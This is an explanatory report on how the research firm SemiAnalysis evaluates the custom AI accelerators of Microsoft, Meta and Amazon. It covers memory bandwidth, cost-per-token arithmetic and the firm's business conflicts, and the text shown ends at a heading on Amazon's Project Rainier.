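# SemiAnalysis on the AI chips designed by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

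## What SemiAnalysis does and how it judges a chip

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers semiconductors and the data centres that run AI models. Dylan Patel started it in 2020 as a one-person blog and remains its chief executive and chief analyst. Since 2023 the firm has followed the AI chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, and it publishes estimates of how many exist, what they cost and how well they work. Investors and engineers read SemiAnalysis in large part because the companies disclose little of this information.

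Most AI companies buy their accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, from Nvidia. Hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale, spend tens of billions of dollars a year on such hardware. Those that design their own chips hope to pay less and depend less on Nvidia. SemiAnalysis has changed its view of how well this works, most of all for Amazon.

### What the firm publishes and what it sells

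Patel got into the subject as a teenager moderating hardware forums, then worked for two years at a small financial-risk firm. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said he goes to more than 40 industry conferences a year and learns from engineers which company supplies which, "even though it's not publicly stated anywhere". He said SemiAnalysis had 90 staff, many of them engineers and many others former hedge-fund employees.

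The public knows SemiAnalysis by its newsletter, which the firm says has more than 318,000 subscribers. Most read it free, while a minority pay $500 a year for the full articles. LongPort's *Both Analyst and Investor* describes subscriptions as only a fraction of revenue. The larger business is selling to institutions. Core Research, a series of weekly and occasional reports, is for what the firm calls "people putting capital to work". SemiAnalysis also sells consulting and "industry models", which are databases with forecasts, not AI models.

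These products use different kinds of evidence. The Accelerator & HBM Model estimates shipments of each chip to more than 60 customers. SemiAnalysis bases these estimates on factory equipment, wafer starts (the silicon discs that enter production) and orders for packaging, the step that joins a finished chip to its memory. Every advanced accelerator has to go through these steps, so the packaging orders for a chip can be used to estimate the maximum number its owner will receive. SemiAnalysis tracks racks separately because a chip that has left the factory may still wait months for one.

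The Datacenter Industry Model covers more than 6,500 structures and estimates how much power each one draws and who uses it. It relies partly on satellite images, which show construction well but reveal little about what happens indoors. For example, in *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) described three Amazon campuses that looked complete from above, but they did not think the sites were earning meaningful revenue yet.

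A third database, the AI Cloud TCO Model, covers the economics of buying accelerators and selling computing time on them, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*. TCO stands for total cost of ownership, the cost of buying, housing, powering and running a system over its life. Some of the model's inputs, such as the power a chip draws, are easy to check, but SemiAnalysis estimates the private ones, such as the price a hyperscaler pays for its own chip.

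InferenceX is the exception, because anyone can inspect it. It is a free benchmark, first released as InferenceMAX, that measures how fast and how cheaply different chips run openly available AI models. At the launch, SemiAnalysis argued that one-off tests become outdated within weeks because software updates keep changing a chip's performance. The firm therefore repeats a test whenever a configuration changes. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, each point on the benchmark's charts links to the public log of the run that produced it, and a reader with the same hardware can repeat the run.

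Chip vendors take part in the tests. Patel told Sequoia Capital that companies had donated over $50 million of hardware, and in *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) thanked Nvidia and AMD engineers for helping to tune their own companies' chips. The results therefore show how a chip performs when experts have tuned it, which is more useful for comparing hyperscalers than for a small firm choosing what to rent. The cost figures combine publicly measured speeds with estimated costs, although users can enter their own costs.

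In February 2026 the benchmark covered only Nvidia and AMD chips, though SemiAnalysis promised to add Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 later that year. So for most of the period since 2023, SemiAnalysis judged custom chips (those a company designs for its own data centres) from specifications, supply-chain reports and its cost model, without public tests of its own.

Much of that reasoning is behind a paywall, so outsiders can seldom see how the firm arrived at a forecast, though they can often check whether it came true. The free part of *Amazon's AI Resurgence* gives the conclusion of its cost comparison and refers readers to the TCO model for the detail. The forecast of Trainium volumes for 2026 and 2027 is for paying subscribers, and the quarterly figures are in a separate product.

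### Who pays for the research

SemiAnalysis sells research to investors who trade shares of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and to companies it covers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that "all hyperscalers" trust the firm's data-centre model. The Information reported in April 2026 that SemiAnalysis projected revenue of more than $100 million for the year.

SemiAnalysis shares its arguments with paying clients before the public. The same article on Amazon says that Core Research subscribers had its thesis a month earlier, and that shares in one supplier singled out for them had risen 73% since. Some clients may therefore have acted on an argument before it is published. Because SemiAnalysis sells to investors, it also has reason to prefer a striking call to a dull one, and it advertises the article as "another out-of-consensus call".

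SemiAnalysis has rules against the most obvious conflicts of interest. Its *Compliance Polices* says that staff need approval for every trade, that the firm restricts their trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, and that it issues no ratings or price targets. The firm is not a member of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, though it says its research practices meet FINRA's standards.

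SemiAnalysis still moved closer to investing in 2026. TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026) reported accusations that the firm was acting as both player and referee. According to the article, a SemiAnalysis report in early June predicted delays to a type of optical networking and pushed down the share prices of its makers, and by the end of the month the firm was promoting an optics fund with the asset manager Tema. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) recorded that a private fund bearing the firm's name, SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, filed a notice with the US securities regulator in July. Rules on staff members' personal accounts do not determine what such a fund may hold. In September the firm bought Citrini Research, which advises on share investments, for an undisclosed price, according to Bloomberg news relayed by 董 in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*.

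None of this shows that a particular judgement about a chip is wrong, or that anyone paid for it. The clients want different things. Amazon might enjoy praise of Trainium, but a hedge fund that buys shares because of undeserved praise loses money and may cancel. Access to Nvidia also hasn't stopped SemiAnalysis from publishing negative views of its chips. The Information reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, praised InferenceX on stage in the spring of 2026, and that Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips several days later. Evidence that others can check, such as benchmark runs and dated forecasts, deserves the most weight, and an unpublished cost estimate that supports a bold headline deserves less.

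### Why hyperscalers design chips, and who makes them

The most obvious reason to design a custom chip is to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. A company that buys an Nvidia accelerator pays for its manufacture and for Nvidia's research, software and profit. A custom chip avoids much of that extra expense but adds a fixed design cost. A hypothetical design cost of $500 million would add $500 to each chip in a run of a million, but $10,000 to each in a run of 50,000. Only companies that need enormous numbers of chips for their own use can spread the cost over enough of them.

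The other motive is to match the chip to the work it will run. Patel argued to Sequoia Capital that the largest gains come from designing the AI model, the software and the chip together. His example was the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which sized the parts of one of its models to suit Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. He considers Google's TPU an excellent chip, but it runs DeepSeek's models badly. A hyperscaler that knows its workload can design a chip for it, but this is risky because a chip takes years to develop and AI models change faster than that.

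Several companies share the work of producing each chip. An in-house team, such as Amazon's Annapurna Labs, decides what the chip should do and writes the software for it. A back-end partner, typically Broadcom, Marvell or the Taiwanese firm Alchip, turns the design into a physical layout of transistors and wires, supplies ready-made blocks such as the circuits that send data off the chip, and often manages production. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and holds the AI model's parameters and working data.

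A hyperscaler with its own chip buys from TSMC and the same memory makers as Nvidia, so it still competes with Nvidia for factory capacity, packaging and HBM. It also pays a margin to its design partner, though usually a smaller one than Nvidia's.

### Why memory sets the pace

An AI model's parameters are the numbers that determine its behaviour. They are set during training, and running the trained model to produce output is called inference. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During inference, it first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill that requires a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read from its memory, usually limits the speed of decode.

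Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip that reads 4 trillion bytes per second. The chip must read all 100 billion bytes to produce one token, which takes a fortieth of a second, so a single user can get at most 40 tokens per second. Each token also requires about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion operations, which a chip capable of 2,000 trillion operations per second finishes in a ten-thousandth of a second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would not raise the limit of 40 tokens per second.

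Engineers call the number of operations per byte read arithmetic intensity. The invented chip can perform 500 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, but the task needs only two. Serving many users at once raises the task's intensity, because the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. With 250 users, the task would reach 500 operations per byte and keep the chip fully busy. In practice, the chip must also read a KV cache, a store of intermediate results, for each conversation, and users cannot share it. If each of 50 users has a cache of 2 billion bytes, the chip has to read twice as much per step, and the maximum speed for each user falls to 20 tokens per second.

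So no single number describes a chip's speed. Patel gave Sequoia Capital the example of a machine that produces 1,000 tokens per second when it serves 100 users at 10 tokens per second each, but only 250 when it serves one user as fast as it can. Each token costs four times as much in the second case. InferenceX plots the whole curve between such extremes.

Large models need many chips, so the links between chips matter. A scale-up network joins a limited group of accelerators so tightly that they work almost as one machine. Ten of the invented chips could each hold a tenth of the model and read their shares simultaneously. This would raise the single-user ceiling towards 400 tokens per second, though the time spent exchanging results would keep it below that. A slower scale-out network joins many such groups into a cluster. Scale-up links matter especially for mixture-of-experts models,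 which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Patel and colleagues explain that when different chips hold different sub-networks, every chip may need to exchange data with every other.

Chip designs differ in how they connect chips to each other, as well as in how fast those connections are. Patel says Nvidia's NVLink connects up to 72 GPUs through switches, while Google's links join about 8,000 chips without switches, so data has to pass through other chips on the way.

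### Performance per TCO

SemiAnalysis prefers to judge a chip by dividing its useful output by its total cost of ownership, usually expressed per chip per hour. A system that costs $35,000 per chip and runs for four years, about 35,000 hours, costs roughly a dollar per chip per hour before electricity, buildings, staff and financing.

Suppose that chip A generates 12 million tokens an hour and costs $4 an hour all told. Chip B generates 4 million and costs $1. B has a third of the speed at a quarter of the cost:

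| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour | 12 million | 4 million |
| Cost per hour | $4 | $1 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.33 | $0.25 |

B has much weaker specifications than A but produces a third more text per dollar. It could easily lose that advantage. If immature software holds B to 70% of its expected speed, its cost rises to $0.36 per million tokens and A becomes the cheaper chip. The buyer also needs three times as many B chips, so a cost estimate that leaves out the extra racks and cables will make B look cheaper than it is. B's price also matters little if users need responses faster than it can deliver.

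The result also depends on which kind of performance the calculation uses. If B has a third of A's memory bandwidth but only a sixth of its arithmetic speed, it still generates more text per dollar. On work that arithmetic limits, which includes much of training, it delivers only two-thirds as much per dollar. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues based their case for Amazon's Trainium2 on a similar difference. They judged it behind Nvidia on training arithmetic per dollar but ahead on memory bandwidth per dollar, so it suited a customer whose training involves a great deal of text generation.

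### Four meanings of dependence on Nvidia

The most obvious measure of a hyperscaler's dependence on Nvidia is the share of its chips that it buys from Nvidia, but that share varies with whether it is measured by number, computing or cost. If a company has 100 of Nvidia's chip A and 300 of its own chip B, its own chips make up 75% of the total number, supply half of the computing and account for 43% of the hourly cost. Nvidia's share can also fall while the company's purchases from Nvidia rise, if the company is growing fast enough.

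Bargaining power over price is harder to observe. A hyperscaler with a credible chip of its own can ask Nvidia for better terms, and the threat may save money even if the chip never ships in volume. Shipment counts don't measure this benefit, and contract prices are private.

Most AI developers first wrote their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to another chip takes skilled work. Patel told Sequoia Capital that this barrier has weakened because AI models now write such code well and the big laboratories maintain their own software anyway. He argued that the remaining barrier comes mostly from open models rather than from CUDA itself, because developers design those models for Nvidia's GPUs and everyone who builds on them inherits the preference. A company that runs only its own models can adapt them to its own chip, but a cloud provider cannot do that for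 thousands of customers who arrive with software already written, so it has to offer them Nvidia's GPUs as well.

Nvidia also sells networking equipment, with NVLink connecting GPUs inside a group and InfiniBand and Spectrum-X connecting the groups. A company can avoid this part of the bill and still buy the GPUs. Amazon did so by using its own scale-out network, EFA. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave this as one reason Amazon's AI cloud had fallen behind. They wrote that EFA was slower and harder to use than Nvidia's networks, and that the custom work delayed the arrival of each new Nvidia system.

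## Microsoft and Meta, 2023 to 2026: Maia, Cobalt and MTIA

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023, after Google, Amazon and Meta had shown theirs. In a long assessment published the same day, SemiAnalysis admired much of the design but doubted that the chip could compete with Nvidia's at running large language models.

### Maia 100 and its memory

Patel and Xie (2023), in *Microsoft Infrastructure*, reported that Maia 100 had 105 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon, the most any company had publicly disclosed. They put its speed at 1,600 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit number format, not far from Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for AI, but warned that the comparison was rough because the format was new. Each chip also had its own Ethernet connections, totalling 4.8 terabits per second in each direction, whereas Nvidia's GPUs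 needed separate network cards to reach the rest of a cluster.

Maia 100's weak point was its memory bandwidth of 1.6 trillion bytes per second (1.6 TB/s), less than half the H100's. Microsoft designed the chip before large language models became its main workload. It gave a lot of space to SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor, and fitted fewer stacks of HBM than Nvidia or AMD. SRAM helps when a model keeps reusing the same small set of data, but a large language model's parameters are far too numerous to fit in it.

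If a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters fitted on one chip, Maia 100 could generate at most 16 tokens per second for a single user, and an H100 slightly more than twice as many. Maia would need to serve about 500 users at once to keep its 8-bit arithmetic units busy, even before counting the users' KV caches.

Patel and Xie reported, from what they had heard rather than their own measurements, that Maia 100 had about a third of an H100's throughput on GPT-4 when serving many users. Its lower bandwidth alone would explain a drop to a little under half. Immature software may explain some of the rest, since they noted that Microsoft was still working on it.

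A chip with a third of the speed would be fine at a third of the cost. Patel and Xie thought Microsoft made up for most of the gap by not paying Nvidia's margin on its own chip. That saving couldn't make up for all of it, because three chips need more power and cooling than one. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) estimated that an H100 costs $0.30 to $0.40 an hour to operate, excluding its purchase. If a Maia 100 cost the same to operate, using three of them in place of one H100 would add $21,000 to $28,000 over four years. An H100 cost at least $30,000, according to The Next Platform's *With MTIA v2 Chip, Meta Can Do AI Inference, But Not Training*, so the extra operating cost would consume most of the saving even if the Maia chips were free.

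Response time was a further problem. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs could serve large groups of users at once and still respond quickly enough to each. Maia would have to serve smaller groups to respond as quickly, which would further raise the cost per token. Patel and Xie concluded that it could not compete in chatbots or in many of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. It did better with the smaller GPT-3.5, but they expected such models to disappear.

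SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to deploy few Maia chips compared with its orders from Nvidia and AMD. Maia's successor, codenamed Braga, would have a better balance between SRAM and HBM, but SemiAnalysis did not expect it until late 2025 or 2026, when it would compete with a newer generation of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis still called Microsoft's first attempt "quite strong" and rated it well above Amazon's Trainium on paper.

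Microsoft's later account of Maia 100 agrees with theirs on the manufacturing process, the Ethernet bandwidth, the liquid cooling and the new number formats, but leaves out memory bandwidth, the figure that matters most to their estimate. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote two years later that Microsoft had neither made Maia 100 in large numbers nor used it for production work. That fits the 2023 forecast, but both come from the same firm.

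### Cobalt replaces Intel and AMD

Microsoft announced Cobalt 100 alongside Maia. Cobalt is a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs operating systems, databases and ordinary applications. It has 128 cores designed by Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs. Arm used to license mainly individual components, which its customers assembled themselves. For Cobalt, it supplied a "compute subsystem", a large block of cores that it had already laid out and checked. Microsoft joined two of these blocks to make one processor.

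This approach saves a lot of time. Arm had boasted that one hyperscaler went from starting a project to working silicon in 13 months, and Patel and Xie thought the customer was probably Microsoft. Cobalt was already running Teams and Azure SQL databases when Microsoft announced it.

Cobalt's success does little to reduce Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia, because Microsoft would otherwise buy most of these CPUs from Intel or AMD. Nvidia sells a CPU called Grace, but mostly supplies it with its own GPUs. A CPU has far less capacity for parallel arithmetic and far less memory bandwidth than a GPU, so Cobalt cannot take over the work of running a large model, and servers full of accelerators still need CPUs.

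### Maia 200 and the plans for 2027

Braga became Maia 200, which Microsoft launched in January 2026. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* relayed a report by The Information that the chip had been due in mid-2025. The reported causes of the delay were design changes that OpenAI wanted, instability in simulations and high staff turnover. SemiAnalysis's 2023 prediction was closer to the actual launch date than the mid-2025 target was.

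The specifications in Microsoft's *Maia 200* show how far the company changed the balance of the design:

| | Maia 100, according to SemiAnalysis | Maia 200, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 105 billion | Over 140 billion |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,600 trillion | Over 5,000 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 7 TB/s |
| Operations per byte read | 1,000 | About 700 |
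| Network bandwidth, each way | 0.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s |

Arithmetic speed roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth more than quadrupled. Patel and Xie had expected this correction, and it supports their diagnosis of Maia 100.

Microsoft claims that Maia 200 offers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its fleet, but doesn't name that hardware. It also claims three times the 4-bit arithmetic performance of Amazon's Trainium3 and more 8-bit performance than Google's seventh-generation TPU. These two comparisons use peak arithmetic rates, which seldom determine how fast a chip generates text. HotHardware noted that Microsoft published no direct comparison with Nvidia's GPUs.

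Maia 200 also doesn't use Nvidia's networking. Dighe and Levin (2026) explained in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* that direct links join the chips in groups of four, and standard Ethernet switches join those groups into a scale-up network of up to 6,144 chips. Microsoft can buy the switches from several suppliers and needs no separate scale-out network.

The number of chips in use is less clear. In January, Microsoft said it had deployed Maia 200 near Des Moines, Iowa, and would next deploy it near Phoenix, Arizona. It planned to use the chip for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, among other models. Yet ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference later that year, said the company was still "preparing to deploy" it. Both accounts could be right if the first installation was small, but Microsoft gave no quantities at the launch.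 At the conference, Microsoft showed Maia 200 coming close to its theoretical limit in matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. That is a good sign for the design, but a test of one operation cannot establish the cost of serving a whole model.

Microsoft announced much larger plans in October 2026. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026), the company will deploy several gigawatts of Maia systems from 2027 and make them the primary inference system for its own products. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Microsoft building of about 300 megawatts could hold over 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, so a gigawatt would power roughly half a million. Peddie's *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (2026) reported that the next chip, Maia 300, is due in 2027. InfoQ added that practitioners had questioned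 the announcement's main efficiency claim, which concerned tokens per watt.

These plans are hard to reconcile with what SemiAnalysis had written on 12 November 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues placed Microsoft "dead last" among the hyperscalers in custom chips and said it wasn't even trying to catch up. They thought OpenAI's chip programme looked much better than Maia. They suggested Microsoft might end up serving OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own chip, because it has access to the designs.

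SemiAnalysis's low ranking of Microsoft was reasonable when the company had only Maia 100 and a late successor. SemiAnalysis was wrong to claim that Microsoft wasn't trying, because Microsoft launched Maia 200 less than three months later, after years of design work. Its comparison of Microsoft with OpenAI was about chips still in development, so Maia 200's launch doesn't show whether that comparison was right. Microsoft's targets for 2027 cover only inference for its own products, so even if it meets them, Azure customers whose software requires CUDA will still need Nvidia's GPUs.

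### MTIA started with recommendations

For most of this period, Meta had no cloud customers and could design chips solely for its own software. Its first accelerator, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), ran the recommendation models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These models store information about users and content in huge tables and look up small, scattered pieces of it. They need a lot of memory, but memory bandwidth matters less than it does for a language model. Meta could therefore use the cheaper memory found in laptops, and the first MTIA drew only 25 watts.

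Meta announced its first MTIA chip in May 2023. Patel and Wong (2023), in *Meta Custom Silicon*, pointed out that it could only do inference, although its name stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. They also questioned Meta's comparison with an unnamed GPU, which they concluded, after asking around, was probably one of Nvidia's older Ampere models. They judged that MTIA had worse performance per watt than Nvidia's newer chips in most workloads. They acknowledged that MTIA was old too, as Meta had received the chips in 2021, and they saw the first generation largely as a way to develop the software. According to their data, Meta was the largest buyer of H100s in 2023.

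Meta's second-generation MTIA, in 2024, still did not train models, but it showed how a specialised chip could save money. The Next Platform calculated that if Meta could make its cards for $2,000 to $3,000, an H100 would cost 10 to 15 times as much but could do only 5.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. The calculation uses peak speeds and a guessed price, but a large cost advantage is plausible when a company runs the same kind of model billions of times a day and can leave out everything that model doesn't need.

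### Four more generations

In March 2026, Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) set out a plan to move from recommendations to generative AI. Meta had already deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, and it described four newer ones:

| Chip | Main purpose | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendations | Laboratory tests finished |
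| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

Only one of the four chips was in production, so "four chips in two years" mainly describes the pace of design. Meta aims to release a new chip about every six months by building each one from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that it can upgrade separately. The last three chips also fit the same racks. This approach reduces the risk that a chip's intended workload will change during design, as happened with Microsoft's Maia 100. Meta calls memory bandwidth the most important factor in generative AI inference, and the MTIA 500 should have 4.5 times the MTIA 300's bandwidth.

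Meta also tries to avoid tying its software to one type of chip. Its engineers write models in PyTorch, a widely used framework that began at Meta. They can run the same production models on GPUs and MTIA without rewriting them, which makes CUDA less of an obstacle.

Meta received its first 12 MTIA 450 chips on 1 September 2026. *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that their performance was within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations. The chips also ran models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta now expects to deploy the MTIA 450 in the first half of 2027. *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* (杨) reported that the MTIA 500 should follow at the end of 2027 and that Meta has committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips over the next 12 months.

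### Rivos, Olympus and Phoebe

SemiAnalysis gave a much less flattering account of Meta's chip programme in July 2026. In *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) argued that internal politics and frequent changes of plan had led to expensive mistakes. Their main example was Rivos, a chip start-up that Meta bought in 2025 for more than $2.5 billion.

Developers could program the processor cores Rivos had designed much as they program Nvidia's GPUs, which they could not do with MTIA. The purchase also gave Meta the staff to manage chip production without a partner such as Broadcom. Ma and colleagues thought Meta could have built such a team for perhaps $100 million a year, so the purchase price would have paid for the team for about 25 years. Bringing this work in-house would reduce Meta's dependence on Broadcom, which is separate from its dependence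 on Nvidia.

Meta had intended to use Rivos's technology in a chip called Olympus, but cancelled the chip after buying the company. Ma and colleagues blamed an overambitious design and software that was far from ready. They reported that Meta would continue with its existing architecture through the MTIA 600. A new project, Phoebe, would use Rivos's technology. Meta would send the finished design to the factory in 2028, and chips would reach data centres some time after that.

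Much of the account relies on unnamed sources. Former employees said that Yee Jiun Song, the head of Meta's chip work, had pushed for the purchase against the wishes of some of his staff and then lost interest. Unnamed insiders also said that few people in the division understood the purchase, and that some expect Meta to cancel Phoebe too. Former employees may know a great deal about a failed project, but they may also have grievances. Ma and colleagues state the purchase price, the cancellation of Olympus and the date for Phoebe as facts, without giving a source.

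Song has since confirmed the cancellation. In remarks reported by 杨 in September, he said that Olympus would have handled both training and inference and had been due in 2028 or 2029. He said cost was a main reason for dropping it, because a chip about 30% more expensive would be unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. Both explanations could be true, since ambitious designs are often expensive. In those remarks, he did not answer the criticisms of the Rivos purchase or of Meta's management.

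With Olympus cancelled, Meta's published schedule has no chip designed mainly to train large language models, though Meta says the MTIA 450 and 500 could support such training as a secondary use. So for now, Meta's own chips threaten Nvidia's sales for inference much more than its sales for training.

### Meta's custom servers

Meta also redesigns the servers that hold Nvidia's chips, partly to keep Nvidia from supplying everything in them. Its H100 server, Grand Teton, had an extra tray with four Broadcom switches and more storage. Meta's engineers wanted to use the storage to save the state of long training runs, and to be free to use other companies' network cards. Ma and colleagues found that Meta's AI teams used much less of the storage than expected, and that its software still relied on Nvidia's version of the networking protocol, so changing suppliers was never realistic. They concluded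 that Meta paid more, depended on Nvidia's networking as much as before and became more dependent on Broadcom.

Ma and colleagues also criticised Ariel, Meta's version of Nvidia's GB200 rack. The standard version has two GPUs for each CPU, but Ariel has one. The extra CPUs and their memory suit recommendation models. But each rack has only 36 GPUs, so Meta had to connect two racks to form a scale-up network of 72. This required twice as many switches and slowed communication between the racks.

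SemiAnalysis calculated that Ariel's total cost of ownership was 14% higher than the standard rack's, and said that choosing it cost Meta billions of dollars. A 14% premium comes to $2 billion only if the standard racks would have cost about $14 billion. The recommendation teams may also have benefited from some of the extra spending, even though the language-model teams did not. Meta's later decision to buy the standard configuration for the next generation, GB300, is stronger evidence against Ariel.

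Ma and colleagues feared Meta was about to repeat the mistake with AMD. Meta had ordered a version of AMD's MI450 GPU with half the processing silicon and half the memory stacks, again to suit recommendation models. They expected the researchers who build Meta's language models to reject it and ask for Nvidia's Rubin chips instead. They publicly urged both companies to switch to the full MI450, which they thought could compete with Rubin.

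## Amazon from 2023 to late 2025: Trainium2 and Project Rainier

Amazon started designing data centre chips years before Microsoft, but SemiAnalysis at first thought Amazon's attachment to its own hardware would hurt it in AI. *Amazon's Cloud Crisis* (Patel, 2023) predicted that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, would lose its lead as customers moved to AI.

### The Cloud Crisis argument

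Patel thought Amazon could make good chips. He praised Nitro, a chip that takes over security, networking and management work from each server's main processor, leaving more of that processor for customers to rent. He estimated that Nitro saved Amazon over $7 billion a year. Graviton, Amazon's CPU, saved more than $300 million in 2022 and cost about $100 million a year to develop.

Nitro and Graviton suit ordinary cloud computing, where many customers rent small parts of servers and work independently. Training a large AI model, by contrast, requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data constantly. Patel argued that Amazon's culture, business decisions and choices in custom processors and networks could cause it to fall behind. In 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues said the prediction had come true and singled out Amazon's scale-out network, EFA. By then, Microsoft's Azure was adding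 more cloud revenue each quarter than AWS.

SemiAnalysis's own account suggests that the network was only part of the problem, and that Amazon might have fallen behind even with Nvidia's networks. SemiAnalysis attributed Azure's lead in AI entirely to its partnership with OpenAI, and said that large customers like OpenAI mattered more to AWS's growth than advanced software.

Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia2, both from 2022, were nearly the same chip, but Inferentia2 had half as many links to other chips. In *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) judged that neither could compete at training or running the most advanced generative models because of weak hardware, slow networks and software bugs.

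Amazon still used the chips to train simpler models, such as those that detect credit card fraud, and ran a shopping assistant on more than 80,000 of them during its Prime Day sale in 2024. Like Meta with its first MTIA, Amazon could use a mediocre chip for workloads it controlled.

### Trainium2

Trainium2 was a much more serious attempt. Patel and colleagues reported that it could perform 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second and had 96 GB of HBM with 2.9 TB/s of bandwidth. It drew about 500 watts.

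Patel and colleagues put Trainium2's arithmetic intensity at about 226 operations per byte, compared with 300 to 560 for Nvidia's H100 and GB200 and Google's TPU v6e. When a model's parameters take up two bytes each, serving one more user adds about one operation per byte read. Ignoring KV caches, Trainium2 would therefore need about 226 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the other chips would need at least 300. They thought the lower ratio might suit mixture-of-experts models, which require a chip to read many parameters for relatively little arithmetic.

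A chip can have a low ratio simply because it is slow at arithmetic, so a low ratio is not necessarily an advantage. Trainium2's memory was also slightly slower than the H100's. In 2024, SemiAnalysis explained that Amazon had limited the memory's speed in firmware and might later offer a 3.2 TB/s version. In *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) blamed Samsung, whose memory was slower than its competitors'.

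### Chips wired to their neighbours

Amazon offered Trainium2 in scale-up networks of 16 or 64 chips. Both use a torus, a grid in which each chip connects directly to its neighbours and the links at each edge wrap around to the opposite side. The smaller network is a flat four-by-four grid. The larger one, which Amazon calls an UltraServer, stacks four of these grids into a block. Each chip in the block has six neighbours, and data takes six hops to reach the farthest chip.

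A torus needs no switches and works with cheap copper cables. SemiAnalysis estimated that cables and connectors cost nearly $1,000 per chip in the 64-chip version. Copper links also fail far less often than optical ones.

Failures of the chips themselves are a bigger problem. AI software needs a complete block, so when one chip fails, the other 63 can do no useful work. Suppose each chip works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent. All 64 chips would then be working together only 94% of the time, so Amazon would lose 6% of its capacity with only 0.1% of its chips broken. SemiAnalysis suggested that Amazon could extend the torus to 256 chips, but on the same assumptions that block would be complete only 77% of the time. Google limits the damage in its larger networks with optical switches that route around a broken block. SemiAnalysis thought Amazon had avoided these switches because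 of their cost and complexity.

A torus also handles mixture-of-experts models poorly, because the messages between all the chips compete for the same links. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that Amazon's communication software did not support these all-to-all exchanges. Amazon replied that it had supported them for a year and that an entry in its public issue tracker was out of date. SemiAnalysis added Amazon's reply to the article. The hardware limit remained, and Amazon later added switches with Trainium3.

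SemiAnalysis also corrected its description of the wider network. It had assumed that Amazon used separate networks for traffic between accelerators and ordinary traffic such as storage, but in December 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Amazon sends both through the same network. Neither correction changed the chip's specifications, but they show that even a very detailed SemiAnalysis report can contain wrong guesses about how Amazon's systems work.

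### Why Anthropic could use a chip with weak software

AI researchers usually write a model in PyTorch and let a compiler turn it into instructions for the chip. Patel and colleagues found that, on Trainium, the route from PyTorch to the chip had many bugs, especially with complicated models. Meta, which employed many of PyTorch's developers, hardly used that route, so Amazon and Google had to do most of the maintenance.

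Amazon also let programmers bypass the compiler. It published much of the chip's instruction set, along with exact timings, and introduced a language called NKI for writing kernels, the short routines that do most of a model's arithmetic. Some engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could go further and write the chip's low-level instructions directly. SemiAnalysis thought Amazon's openness made this work easier than on Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia hides many such details.

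This approach makes sense for Anthropic because a language model repeats the same few operations in every layer. If a few engineers make one important kernel 10% faster, Anthropic benefits on hundreds of thousands of chips, while a start-up that rents 50 chips would gain almost nothing from the same work. Trainium2 could therefore be a good chip for Anthropic but a poor one for most AWS customers. In 2024, SemiAnalysis said Trainium2 had no other major customers yet, but expected the data company Databricks to become the second-largest outside user.

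### Project Rainier on paper

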